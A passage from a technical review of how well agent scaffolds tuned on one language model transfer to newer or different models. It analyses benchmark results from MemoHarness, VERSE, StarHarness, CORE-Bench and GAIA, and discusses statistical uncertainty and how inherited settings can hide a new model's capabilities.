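The same scaffolds also helped models that were not successors of GPT-5.4. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini gained 46.3 points on ITBench, 17.5 on EnterpriseOps-Gym and 40.4 on AutomationBench. Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen models gained 44.4, 20.6 and 27.3 points on the same three benchmarks.

On ITBench the mini model scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5, at 79.4 against 78.7. The difference is too small to mean much, since a pass rate near 79% on 40 tasks would have a standard error of about 6 points. But the two models were 17.7 points apart with the default scaffold, so the tuned scaffold seems to make up for much of the smaller model's weakness.

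In *MemoHarness*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) moved a scaffold across more model families. They tuned it on OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex with tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems, and tested it on 18 other tasks from the same benchmark. The optimizer edits six parts of the scaffold, from how it assembles the model's input to how it processes the final answer. It also saves a record of past runs, with a diagnosis of each failure.

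| Model | Original scaffold | MemoHarness | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (tuned on) | 72.2 | 80.6 | 8.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.0 | 58.3 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.1 | 69.4 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.4 | 52.8 | 8.4 |
| GLM-5 | 50.0 | 73.3 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.0 | 53.8 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 33.3 | 44.4 | 11.1 |

All six other models improved, by 10 points on average, or 7.4 without GLM-5. None of them is a successor to GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-4.1 is an older model from the same developer, and the others come from different developers.

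Individual gains are uncertain because one task out of 18 is worth 5.6 points, and Huang and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The rise in all six scores is better evidence. If the scaffold had no effect and the results were independent, that would happen about once in 64 experiments, but the results are not fully independent because every model attempted the same 18 tasks.

During this transfer, MemoHarness also adjusted the scaffold before each task by looking up similar past cases, though it got no feedback on whether the adjustments worked. The models therefore received both the scaffold and a method for adapting it. An evaluator who copied only the final prompt and tools might see a smaller benefit.

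### Ten scaffolds with little effect

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest test. They tuned ten scaffolds on an unnamed small commercial model, with a larger model from the same family as proposer. Eight came from four published optimizers, each run with and without the VERSE testing tools. The other two came from optimizers that also rewrote their own instructions and tools as they ran.

They then ran the scaffolds unchanged on two open models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model made three attempts at each of 108 software repairs from SWE-rebench, a regularly updated collection of real bug reports. Wang and colleagues report an average gain close to zero across the ten scaffolds.

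On DeepSeek V3.2, eight of the ten scaffolds scored below the default's 28.1%, and the average loss was 1.6 points. This may be mild negative transfer, but the default's score had a standard error of 2.2 points. On Qwen3-Coder-480B, most scaffolds scored within 2.5 points of the default's 13.9%. The one clear improvement was a scaffold from the optimizer HarnessX with the VERSE tools, which scored 21.0%.

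Scaffolds tuned on Terminal-Bench did no better. Seven of ten scored below the default on Qwen3-Coder-480B, and the average loss was 1.8 points.

This table groups the experiments by how the new model relates to the one used for tuning. Where an experiment covered several scaffolds, benchmarks or models, the table gives the range of results.

| New model | Experiment | Gain over the starting scaffold, in points |
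|---|---|---|
| Successor | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, Esakkiraja and colleagues | 10.7 to 27.9 |
| Smaller sibling | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-mini, Esakkiraja and colleagues | 17.5 to 46.3 |
| Older model, same developer | GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-4.1, Huang and colleagues | 3.8 |
| Different developer | GPT-5.4 to Qwen 27B models, Esakkiraja and colleagues | 20.6 to 44.4 |
| Different developer | GPT-5.3-Codex to five models, Huang and colleagues | 5.3 to 23.3 |
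| Different family | Unnamed small model to Qwen3-Coder-480B, software repairs, Wang and colleagues | −1.9 to 7.1 |
| Different family | Unnamed small model to DeepSeek V3.2, software repairs, Wang and colleagues | −3.7 to 0.9 |

How the models are related explains little of this pattern. Scaffolds tuned on GPT-5.4 helped Qwen models about as much as they helped GPT-5.4. The VERSE experiments also crossed model families but found almost no benefit. Only the first row matches the situation evaluators face after a release, and it covers one pair of models.

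### Common errors and individual quirks

Wang and colleagues suggest that fixes for errors common to many models transfer, while fixes for one model's quirks do not. They base this on the scaffold that succeeded. With the default scaffold, Qwen3-Coder-480B edited files by putting the new text inside a shell command, and quotation marks in the text often broke the command. The successful scaffold includes a separate editing tool that avoids this problem. The model used the tool in all 108 runs and solved eight tasks that it had previously failed because quotation marks broke the command and left the file unchanged. Those eight tasks, out of 108, account for the whole 7.4-point gain.

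Another VERSE scaffold, with instructions aimed at the small model's habits, did not help Qwen3-Coder-480B. The explanation fits both cases, but Wang and colleagues formed it after seeing the results, and only one scaffold supports the part about when a scaffold does help another model.

Even the quotation-mark problem is less common than the explanation implies. The same scaffold raised DeepSeek V3.2's score by only 0.9 points. That model's default score was twice as high, and it may have had less trouble editing files. The problem does not arise in the Terminal-Bench set-up, because the model never sends file edits through quoted shell text there. A fix like this helps only where the new model still makes the error and the tasks give it a chance to make it.

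The StarHarness results fit the explanation better, with the addition that many of those edits fixed problems any model would have with the test environment. The server in EnterpriseOps-Gym rejects requests with certain empty fields, so the tuned scaffold removes those fields. It also states rules that the tool descriptions leave out, such as which related fields an agent must update together. In AutomationBench, the scaffold tells the model to calculate relative dates from the simulated clock.

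A successor can use these repairs even if it behaves differently, because the server, rules and clock are the same. Repairs to the environment are a third category, beside common errors and quirks, and are probably the safest to inherit. SWE-rebench has less room for such repairs because its tasks come from many separate software projects.

With MemoHarness, GLM-5 gained 23.3 points and GPT-4.1 gained 3.8, though both started at 50%. Because they had the same room for improvement, the difference does not fit Huang and colleagues' suggestion that a stronger or better-adjusted starting point may leave less room. GLM-5 may have made more of the errors that the scaffold repairs, but Huang and colleagues did not test the scaffold's parts separately for each model, so the cause remains unknown.

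A simpler explanation for the VERSE result is that the scaffolds had produced little gain that could transfer. Nine of the ten had improved the small model by only 0.6 to 4.3 points. If a third of any gain carried over to a successor, the ITBench scaffold would add more than 11 points, but those nine VERSE scaffolds would each add at most 1.4, too little for the experiment to detect reliably. The near-zero average is therefore compatible with modest transfer.

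Researchers could test this explanation by removing the edits one at a time. Before the new model arrives, they would label each edit as an environment repair, a fix for a common error or a fix for a quirk. The ITBench scaffold has four accepted edits, so testing the new model once without each edit would take 4 × 40 = 160 runs. If the explanation is right, removing a quirk fix would not lower the new model's score and might raise it.

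The VERSE experiment also doesn't test whether quirks persist from one version of a model to the next, because it moved a scaffold from a commercial model to DeepSeek V3.2. Successive models from one developer may share training data and methods, so an instruction that corrects a habit of the old model could still help the new one.

### The missing comparison with a fresh search

Let x_default be the default scaffold, x_old the one tuned on the earlier model, and x_fresh the one that a new search on the new model would find. Frozen-transfer experiments usually measure

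gain over default = f_new(x_old) − f_new(x_default).

Evaluators who want the new model's highest score also need

cost of inheriting = f_new(x_fresh) − f_new(x_old).

The full gain from a fresh search is the gain from the inherited scaffold plus whatever the fresh search adds. On ITBench, the inherited scaffold raised GPT-5.5's score by 27.9 points to 78.7, so a fresh search could add at most 21.3 more. If a fresh search could reach only 79, using the inherited scaffold would lose just 0.3 points. If it could reach 90, a report based on the inherited scaffold would understate the model's capability by more than 11 points, despite the 27.9-point gain.

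A scaffold tuned on an older model can greatly outperform the default on a new model and still fall far short of one tuned on the new model itself. The gain over the default depends on how poor the default is, while the shortfall depends on what the new model can do that the old one could not. For instance, if GPT-5.5 could manage several sub-agents and GPT-5.4 could not, an optimizer working with GPT-5.4 would reject edits that add sub-agents, and GPT-5.5 would inherit a scaffold without them.

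The comparison would not be very expensive for a large developer. The searches on SWE-rebench in VERSE each took 1,035 to 1,467 executor runs and 15 to 47 hours. Park and colleagues used about 1,000 task runs to tune a scaffold on GAIA2, a benchmark for general assistants. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's median price of $3.26 per run, 1,035 to 1,467 runs would cost about $3,400 to $4,800, excluding the proposer's own tokens. The VERSE searches used small executors, and a frontier model on long tasks could cost much more. A 47-hour search would fit into a ten-day testing period.

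However, one fresh search would often give an unclear answer. When Wang and colleagues repeated complete searches with the four published optimizers, the final scores on SWE-rebench had a standard deviation of about 2 points between repetitions. The difference between two single searches then has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so a gap of less than 5 or 6 points could be chance. Detecting a smaller loss from inheriting would require several searches on each model.

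The fresh search also needs the same budget as the old one, or the inherited scaffold may do better only because more search went into it. A third arm of the experiment could continue the search on the new model from the inherited scaffold. This would measure the value of a warm start, while frozen transfer measures only the value of reusing the scaffold unchanged.

### Two rounds of further tuning

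VERSE includes a small version of that third arm. Wang and colleagues ran their optimizers for two more rounds on Qwen3-Coder-480B and DeepSeek V3.2, starting from the inherited scaffolds. They also ran two of the optimizers from the default scaffold. After two rounds, the best run from an inherited scaffold beat the best run from the default on both models. They conclude that tuning once and then adapting briefly may be a practical way to move to a new model.

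The comparison favors the inherited scaffolds because it uses the best of ten results for them and the best of two for the alternative. If all the starting points were equally good and the results varied as widely as the ten did, the best of ten would lead by about 4 points on Qwen3-Coder-480B and 3 on DeepSeek V3.2. The actual leads were 4.9 points, which is close to what chance would produce, and 8.7 points, which is considerably larger.

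It is fairer to compare the two optimizers that ran from both starting points. The scores below are percentages after two rounds.

| Model | Optimizer | Inherited scaffold | Default scaffold as start | Default without tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Simpler self-editing optimizer | 15.4 | 17.9 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | VERSE | 18.8 | 12.7 | 13.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Simpler self-editing optimizer | 26.2 | 24.4 | 28.1 |
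| DeepSeek V3.2 | VERSE | 27.2 | 23.2 | 28.1 |

The inherited start did better in three of the four pairs, and by 2.4 points on average over all four, which mildly supports a warm start. On DeepSeek V3.2, though, all four searches scored below the untouched default after two rounds of tuning, whichever start they used.

The default starts also reset only the executor's scaffold. The optimizers kept the notes, tools and instructions they had written while tuning on the small model, so these were not true cold starts. The searches ran for two rounds, a third of the original length, so the experiment does not show where a full fresh search would have ended.

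A scaffold's frozen score can be a poor guide to its value as a starting point. The scaffold from HarnessX without the VERSE tools scored 24.7% on DeepSeek V3.2 when frozen, 3.4 points below the default. After one round of tuning, it scored 33.3%, 5.2 points above the default. Evaluators who dropped it after the frozen test would have missed one of the best scaffolds in the experiment. Stoll and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary machine learning, where the best configuration from an earlier search was a good starting point for a new search but a poor final choice.

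In *HARNESSTTT*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) also continued a search on a stronger model. They trained a proposer to write scaffolds for small Qwen executors on problems that a program can score, such as packing circles into a square or speeding up a calculation on a graphics chip. They then continued the search on GPT-5.5 with the learned scaffolds. The combination matched or beat the strongest published system on nine of fourteen problems and came within 1% on four more. Those published systems used other models and budgets, so the comparison does not show how much the scaffolds helped GPT-5.5.

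Evaluators could also reuse the proposer's experience without the old scaffold. Xu and colleagues save the adopted scaffold after each task, with notes on which changes worked and under what conditions. When the proposer had to rewrite a scaffold without test runs or such notes, coding scores on WorkBuddy-Bench fell from 73.4 to 63.2. With notes from a thorough earlier search, coding scores instead rose by 0.9 points, and scores on web and office tasks rose by 4.4 and 5.1 points. But those notes covered the same tasks used in the test. When the proposer could not see the notes for the task at hand, the average gain was 1.9 points. The executor was the same model throughout, so the experiment supports reuse across tasks but did not test reuse across model releases.

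### Prompts

The transfer scores for StarHarness, MemoHarness and VERSE are for complete scaffolds, with prompts, tools and code transferred together, so they cannot show whether an instruction that helped one model helps the next. The VERSE scaffold that helped Qwen3-Coder-480B had a minimal prompt and a large file of code, and its gain came from the editing tool.

Park and colleagues distinguish capability patches, which change what the agent can do, from steering patches, which change only the text it reads. A new tool or a corrected program is a capability patch, while a rule in the prompt or a reminder before a tool call is a steering patch. A corrected program works the same way for every model that calls it, but the effect of a reminder depends on how the model interprets it and whether the model would have made the mistake without it.

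Some text is no riskier to inherit than code. An instruction that describes the environment, such as which clock to use for dates, remains true after a new model is released. But an instruction that corrects behaviour, such as telling an agent to keep working when it tends to stop early, is a guess that the new model needs the same correction. Evaluators could keep the first kind by default and retest the second. The evidence for this advice is indirect, because Esakkiraja and colleagues' scaffolds included both environment descriptions and code, and the scores do not separate their effects.

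The same method of improving prompts can help with one combination of model, scaffold and task and hurt with another. ReasoningBank, which Xu and colleagues used for comparison, leaves the scaffold unchanged and adds lessons from similar past tasks to the prompt. With the OpenCode scaffold, this raised GLM-5's score on the legal benchmark from 59.6 to 71.3, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell from 79.9 to 77.3. With the Codex scaffold, it lowered GLM-5's coding score from 56.8 to 50.2. Each model received lessons from its own runs, so these experiments did not test the same instructions on two models.

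To test a single instruction directly, evaluators could use the same two-by-two comparison as for scaffolds, running the old and new models with and without the instruction. If it raised the old model's score by 6 points and lowered the new model's by 4, testing the new model only with the inherited prompt would hide the loss. With 120 runs per combination, the test would detect only large effects, and repeating it for every sentence of a long prompt would be impractical. Evaluators could first remove all the behavioural instructions together, then test them one by one only if the new model's score rises.

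## How can inherited settings hide a new capability?

Inherited settings can lead evaluators away from a new model's best configuration in four ways. A component that made up for an old model's weakness can restrict a new model that doesn't have that weakness. The ranking of scaffolds can change from one release to the next. The new model may have options that the old one lacked, so there are no earlier results for them. And evaluators may have ruled out a configuration because the old model always failed with it.

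The evidence comes from software projects and general benchmarks, not from dangerous-capability tests. Independent researchers have measured how scaffold rankings change, but most reports about outdated components come from Anthropic, which makes both the models and the scaffolds.

### Components built for an old weakness

Scaffolds contain guesses about what a model can't do by itself. Anthropic describes how some of these guesses went out of date while an employee built a scaffold that writes complete web applications over several hours.

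As Claude Sonnet 4.5's context window (the maximum amount of text it can take in at once) filled up, the model started to finish its work too early, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Letting the model summarize the conversation and continue did not fix this, so the scaffold cleared the window completely and started a fresh copy of the model, which read a handoff file describing the state of the work and the next steps. These context resets took extra tokens and time. Opus 4.5 largely did not have this problem, so the engineer removed the resets and let it work in one continuous session.

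The scaffold for Opus 4.5 had three roles. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator wrote the application in sprints, one feature at a time. After each sprint, an evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would and sent the generator a list of faults. When the engineer asked for a program that makes video games, the scaffold cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent. But the engineer could play the resulting game, while the characters in the single agent's version did not respond to input.

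The engineer then tried to simplify the scaffold. Cutting a lot at once made the results worse and left it unclear which parts had mattered, so the engineer began removing one component at a time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work, and the outcome differed for each component.

| Component | Weakness it made up for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Sonnet 4.5 finished too early as its context window filled up | Dropped for Opus 4.5 |
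| Sprints | Opus 4.5 lost coherence on long builds | Dropped for Opus 4.6 |
| Planner | The generator built too few features from a short request | Kept |
| Evaluator | The generator overlooked faults in its own work | Kept for Opus 4.6, with checks at the end instead of after every sprint |

Without sprints, Opus 4.6 worked coherently for more than two hours on a music-production program. The evaluator was unnecessary for parts the model could already build reliably, but it still helped with the hardest ones. It found that the music program's record button did not record anything.

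This is a developer's own account of a small number of runs, and the engineer judged the applications mostly by using them. Anthropic also benefits if people believe its newer models need less help. But its staff can watch the same scaffold run on several successive models, which few outsiders do as closely.

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) is better evidence that components become unnecessary than that they hide capabilities. Opus 4.6 could do without sprints, but that does not mean sprints had made its work worse. A useless component lowers the score only if it forces the model into a worse way of working or uses up tokens the model needs. If a scaffold uses a quarter of an 8-million-token budget on handoffs and reviews, the model still has 6 million tokens for the task. That would have been enough for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR found gained little beyond 5 million. With a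 budget of 2 million, the same overhead would probably lower the score. *Agent Harness Design* calls the old resets "dead weight" that can limit performance, but does not measure by how much.

Removing one component at a time takes few tests but can miss components that overlap. If the sprints and a sentence in the prompt both make the model work on one feature at a time, removing only one of them changes nothing, so evaluators may keep both. The radical cut avoids this problem, but if the model then does poorly, evaluators can't tell which component it still needed.

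*The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its own coding evaluations. The old prompt told the model to write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line. Anthropic accepted that this rule would sometimes be wrong because earlier models often wrote incorrect comments. The new prompt tells the model to match the surrounding code instead. Anthropic also stopped giving examples of how to use tools, because it found that they limit newer models to "a certain exploration space".

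The point about examples comes closest to describing a hidden capability, since a model that imitates them may never try a better way to use a tool. But Anthropic reports only that scores didn't fall. If the old prompt had hidden much of the models' coding ability, the scores should have risen when Anthropic made the cut. Either the prompt did little harm, or the evaluations were too easy or too noisy to show the improvement. The cut was also smaller than 80% suggests, because Anthropic moved some of the text, such as the instructions for code review, to separate files that the model opens when it needs them.

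### CORE-Bench and the changing order of scaffolds

In CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data of a published paper and has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard used one scaffold, CORE-Agent, for every model so that it could compare them fairly. In December 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported that using CORE-Agent had led the team to badly underestimate Opus 4.5. The model's score nearly doubled when Nicholas Carlini ran it in Claude Code.

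| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

An evaluator who kept CORE-Agent would have concluded that Opus 4.5 was 9 points worse than Opus 4.1, but in Claude Code it was about 36 points better.

The benchmark had 45 tasks, so the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 10 points. CORE-Agent's lead with Opus 4.1 could therefore be chance, but Claude Code's lead with Opus 4.5 is too large for that. The team later corrected grading errors, which raised the Claude Code score from 78% to 95%. The 42% score came from the old grading, so the right comparison is with 78%.

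The leaderboard team was unsure why the gap was so large. It suggested that Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code. Another possibility was that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones, which would make the instructions an outdated component. Sonnet 4 already scored 14 points higher in Claude Code, so tuning that began with the 4.5 models cannot be the whole explanation.

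Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, then repaired the benchmark. They removed 16 tasks, mostly because an agent could find the answer without reproducing the paper. They also corrected others and added ten new ones, leaving 39 tasks. They ran three models in three scaffolds each, including the open-source OpenCode. The numbers in brackets show how many tasks were solved.

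| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 82.1% (32) | 82.1% (32) | Claude Code: 89.7% (35) |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% (39) | 82.1% (32) | Claude Code: 92.3% (36) |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% (20) | 84.6% (33) | Codex CLI: 94.9% (37) |

For Opus 4.5, Claude Code's lead over CORE-Agent shrank from 36 points to 7.6. Both the tasks and the grading had changed, so the scores can't show why CORE-Agent did so much better this time.

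The measured improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 depends on the scaffold. It is 17.9 points with CORE-Agent, 2.6 with Claude Code and zero with OpenCode. A team that used only OpenCode would have seen no improvement, although the new model could solve every task with CORE-Agent.

### What 39 tasks can show

Each task is worth 2.6 points, and each score in the table comes from a single run of the benchmark. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 is 67% to 91% in CORE-Agent and 76% to 96% in Claude Code, so a gap of three tasks could easily be due to chance.

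The difference for GPT-5.4 is much more reliable. With the same reasoning setting, Codex CLI solved 17 tasks that CORE-Agent had failed, and failed none that CORE-Agent had solved. If the two scaffolds were equally good, the chance of all 17 differences going the same way would be about one in 65,000. By the same calculation, a scaffold that fails none of the tasks the other solves must solve at least six more for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. That is a gap of 15 points, so a benchmark of this size can only detect large differences.

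The top five scaffold configurations were also statistically indistinguishable, and even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of 91%.

Some of the differences between the columns may come from other settings. Agents in CORE-Agent had five hours for each task, while those in the other scaffolds had 45 minutes. In one case, Opus 4.6 found the right answer in Claude Code but ran out of time before submitting it. Opus 4.6 also ran with reasoning in Claude Code but without it in CORE-Agent.

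GPT-5.4 had more time in CORE-Agent than in Codex CLI, so a lack of time can't explain its failures there. Its CORE-Agent runs averaged about 36 messages whether they succeeded or failed, while the tasks it failed there but solved in Codex CLI took an average of 75 messages in Codex CLI. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the scaffold limited the model, not the difficulty of the tasks. In one run, CORE-Agent's output format ended the attempt before the model had run the paper's analysis. GPT-5.4 also took 56% of its answers in CORE-Agent from pictures of the figures, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. It often did this after giving up on the original code, and these answers were right only about half the time.

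Nadgir and colleagues also found that Opus 4.5 had identical scores in CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but its results differed on 12 of 39 tasks. For each task, the model succeeded in at least one scaffold, so choosing the best scaffold for every task would have given a score of 100%. The researchers take this as a sign that scaffolds change which tasks a model can solve.

Luck could produce the same pattern. If a model had an 82% chance of solving each task in either scaffold, its results would differ between the two on about 11.5 of the 39 tasks on average. If it had an 85% chance in each of three scaffolds, it would solve a given task in at least one of them 99.7% of the time. Evaluators would have to repeat the runs to find out whether the model reliably solves tasks in one scaffold that it fails in another. Opus 4.5 still solved nearly every task at least once across the scaffolds, which matters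 if an attacker can make many attempts.

### Three scaffolds on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared scaffolds on a larger set of questions, 139 from GAIA's two easier levels. Five models answered each question three times in each scaffold. Starace published the hypotheses and methods before collecting any data, which made it harder to pick the analysis with the most striking result.

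One scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and acting. In the Planner-Actor-Rater scaffold, one copy of the model writes a plan, another carries it out with tools, and a third checks the answer and can send it back. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes one complete plan and then follows it, with no check at the end. These scores are for the harder questions (Level 2) and exclude runs that failed because of a software defect.

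| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 25% | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 points |

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. On the easier questions, the Claude models fit this prediction, as the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, however, all three had gaps of 22 to 28 points. Starace suggests that a capable model may have little room to improve on easy questions, whereas a poor scaffold leaves much of its ability unused on hard ones. Evaluators should not assume that scaffolds matter less with every release. The size of the effect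 also depends on the model family, since GPT-5.5 had the smallest gap on the harder questions.

The best scaffold differed between models. The planner-then-executor scaffold was the worst for Haiku and the best for Gemini. But Haiku's best scaffold was also the best for Opus, so an evaluator who reused it for Opus would have lost no performance.

The 28-point gap for Opus is uncertain, partly because some runs failed. During the experiment, Anthropic's servers began to return an error code that its own software library did not recognize. This ended 314 runs, all with Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. Other faults stopped 34 more, so 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished, and 15 of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level were incomplete.

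The gap for Opus is only 14 points if the runs lost to the defect count as failures, and 31 if they would all have succeeded. Starace's figure of 28 is based on the assumption that the lost runs would have succeeded as often as the others, which may be too optimistic. The error occurred after the software had deleted earlier web addresses from the transcript to save space. This happens in long runs, which probably involve harder questions.

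ReAct also had different tools, including a web browser instead of a search tool, so its scores reflect both the loop and the tools. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools. Their scores differed by only 1 point for Opus but by 26 points for Haiku, so the scaffold's structure can have a large effect by itself.

Starace had planned to use reasoning but ran all five models without it because he was concerned about the cost. A model that reasons before acting may do some of the planning that these scaffolds provide, so the gaps could be smaller in a capability search, where evaluators would normally turn reasoning on. METR's preliminary results point in nearly the opposite direction. Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct, while GPT-5 did better with the more elaborate Triframe. The two studies used different models, tasks and scaffolds, and neither result is safe to apply to the next release.

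### Options the old model did not have

Old results contain no information about settings that didn't exist when evaluators ran the old model. For example, Nadgir and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a budget of 10,000 reasoning tokens, but the "adaptive" mode they used for Opus 4.6 has no budget setting, so evaluators can't carry the old number over.

In the example with 180 configurations, a new yes-or-no option doubles the number to 360, and all the old results have the option off. An optimizer that knows about the option has to predict results for the half where it is on, even if those predictions are poor. A person who copies the old configuration may leave the option off without considering it.

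Most scaffolds pass the full output of every tool to the model. Anthropic instead let Opus 4.6 write code that calls the tools and keeps only the parts of their output it needs. This raised its score on BrowseComp, a web search benchmark, from 45.3% to 61.6%. An evaluator who inherited a scaffold without this option would have reported a score about 16 points lower.

Other new options help much less. Letting Opus 4.6 start sub-agents improved its BrowseComp results by 2.8% over the best runs with a single agent. On the repaired CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored between 92.3% and 97.4% when Nadgir and colleagues let it use up to 1, 3, 6 or 9 sub-agents at once in Codex CLI. Without sub-agents, it had already solved 37 of the 39 tasks (94.9%), so this benchmark could not have shown a large benefit.

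Earlier models could also run code and work with sub-agents, so neither option was completely new with Opus 4.6. Anthropic believes its models have become better at using such options, but its comparison of tool outputs covers only Opus 4.6, so an older model might have gained just as much from filtering them. Evaluators can find a new setting in the developer's documentation, but a new ability to use an old tool may not be listed there.

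### Configurations in which the old model always failed

Suppose the old model failed in all 20 runs with some configuration. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

The old model's success rate in this configuration is therefore probably below 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 runs without a success.

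This calculation gives no information about the new model's success rate unless evaluators assume a limit on how much the rate can change between versions. If they assume that it can rise by at most 10 points, the new model's rate is below 24%.

Large jumps are plausible on long tasks. If a model must get all 20 steps of a task right and the steps are independent, its success rate on the task is its success rate per step raised to the power of 20.

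| Success rate per step | Success rate on the whole task | Chance of no success in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | 79% |
| 90% | 12% | 7% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.01% |

If a task has 20 steps that must all be right, an old model that gets each step right 80% of the time will usually fail all 20 test runs. A new model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the task in more than a third of runs. Evaluators who dropped a configuration because the old model never succeeded with it would miss the new model's capability.

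If the old model failed every time in all 180 configurations, the archived results can't help a search choose which configuration to try first. Failure in every configuration is most likely on the hardest tasks, which Ndzomga's filter would also remove.

Partial credit can help here. In the 20-step example, a model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes about 4 steps on average before its first mistake, while one that succeeds 60% of the time completes 1.5. Both would usually fail the whole task, but counting completed steps would typically tell them apart within 20 runs. An archive that keeps transcripts or intermediate scores is therefore more useful than one that records only success or failure.

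Anthropic reports a milder version of this problem, in which a setting had no effect on an older model. Its scaffold for BrowseComp lets the model condense its transcript when the context window fills, and the developer can set a token budget for this. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% whatever the budget. With the same set-up, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Anthropic attributes the higher scores to the newer models being better at choosing what to remember.

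Someone who had only the Sonnet 4.5 results would reasonably conclude that the budget is unimportant and fix it at a low value. The drop-unimportant strategy, which often failed in Stoll and colleagues' experiments, follows the same logic. But Anthropic's three scores do not show how much of the improvement came from the larger budget, because the newer models may also be better at searching. Separating the two effects would require running the newer models with a small budget as well.

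Anthropic also gives an example in which models played the video game Pokémon and could save notes in a folder. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files, mostly about what characters had said, and was still in the second town. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had ten organized files, including lessons from its own mistakes, and had won three of the game's badges. Evaluators watching Sonnet 3.5 might have removed the folder as a distraction. We would need runs without the folder to tell how much of Opus 4.6's progress depended on its notes.

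### When the inherited scaffold is still the best

Starting over with every release would also hide capabilities. The only perfect score on the repaired CORE-Bench came from Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent, the scaffold that had done badly with Opus 4.5 a few months earlier. If evaluators had abandoned CORE-Agent after that first result, they would have measured Opus 4.6 at 92.3% in Claude Code. CORE-Agent's three-task lead could be chance, but there is no sign that the older scaffold lowered Opus 4.6's score.

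On the easier questions in Starace's experiment, Opus 4.7 also did well with the simplest scaffold, ReAct, scoring 83%. The planning scaffolds did no better once he had excluded the defective runs. GPT-5.5 did better with scaffolds inherited from GPT-5.4 than with a default one.

Basic tools seem to stay useful longest. In late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 49% on SWE-bench Verified with just a command line and a text editor, and Claude Code still relies on both. The model can choose how to use these tools, whereas sprints and context resets fix how it organizes its work. General tools may therefore be safer to inherit than rules about the order of work, although the planner, which also shapes the work, was still useful with Opus 4.6.

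Updating a scaffold can lower scores too. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher with version 0.122 of Codex CLI than with the later version 0.130.0. In the later version, the model ran about two-thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as many tokens. An evaluator who reran GPT-5.1 in the later version to compare it with a new model would have underestimated GPT-5.1 and overestimated the progress between the two models. Evaluators therefore need to record a scaffold's exact version as well as its name.

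Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold to see how much a score depends on the scaffold. A large difference in scores is a clear reason to keep searching, but a small one is less informative because both scaffolds may fall short of the model's maximum. For example, Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but it solved each of the 39 tasks at least once across three scaffolds.

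## Can a search detect that old results mislead it?

A search can detect that an old result no longer holds only by rerunning the same configuration on the new model. As the Bayesian optimization examples showed, it may never rerun a configuration that did badly on the earlier model. Researchers have proved that no method can fully solve this problem unless it assumes a limit on how far scores can shift between versions.

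The evidence here consists of proofs, simulations with artificial scores, and some experiments on tuning neural networks. None of it comes from language-model agents, so it applies to scaffolds only by analogy.

### Two scaffolds and a hundred runs

Suppose evaluators tested two scaffolds on the old model, with 20 runs each. Scaffold A succeeded in 12 runs and scaffold B in 2. On the new model, A would succeed 65% of the time and B 85%, but the evaluators don't know this. They have 100 runs and use Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far (Liu and Li, 2015, *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*).

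The search keeps a probability distribution for each scaffold's success rate. Before every run, it draws one random rate from each distribution and runs the scaffold with the highest draw. It then updates that scaffold's distribution with the result.

With a uniform prior, every success rate is equally likely at the start. After s successes and f failures, the distribution is

Beta(s + 1, f + 1), with an average of (s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

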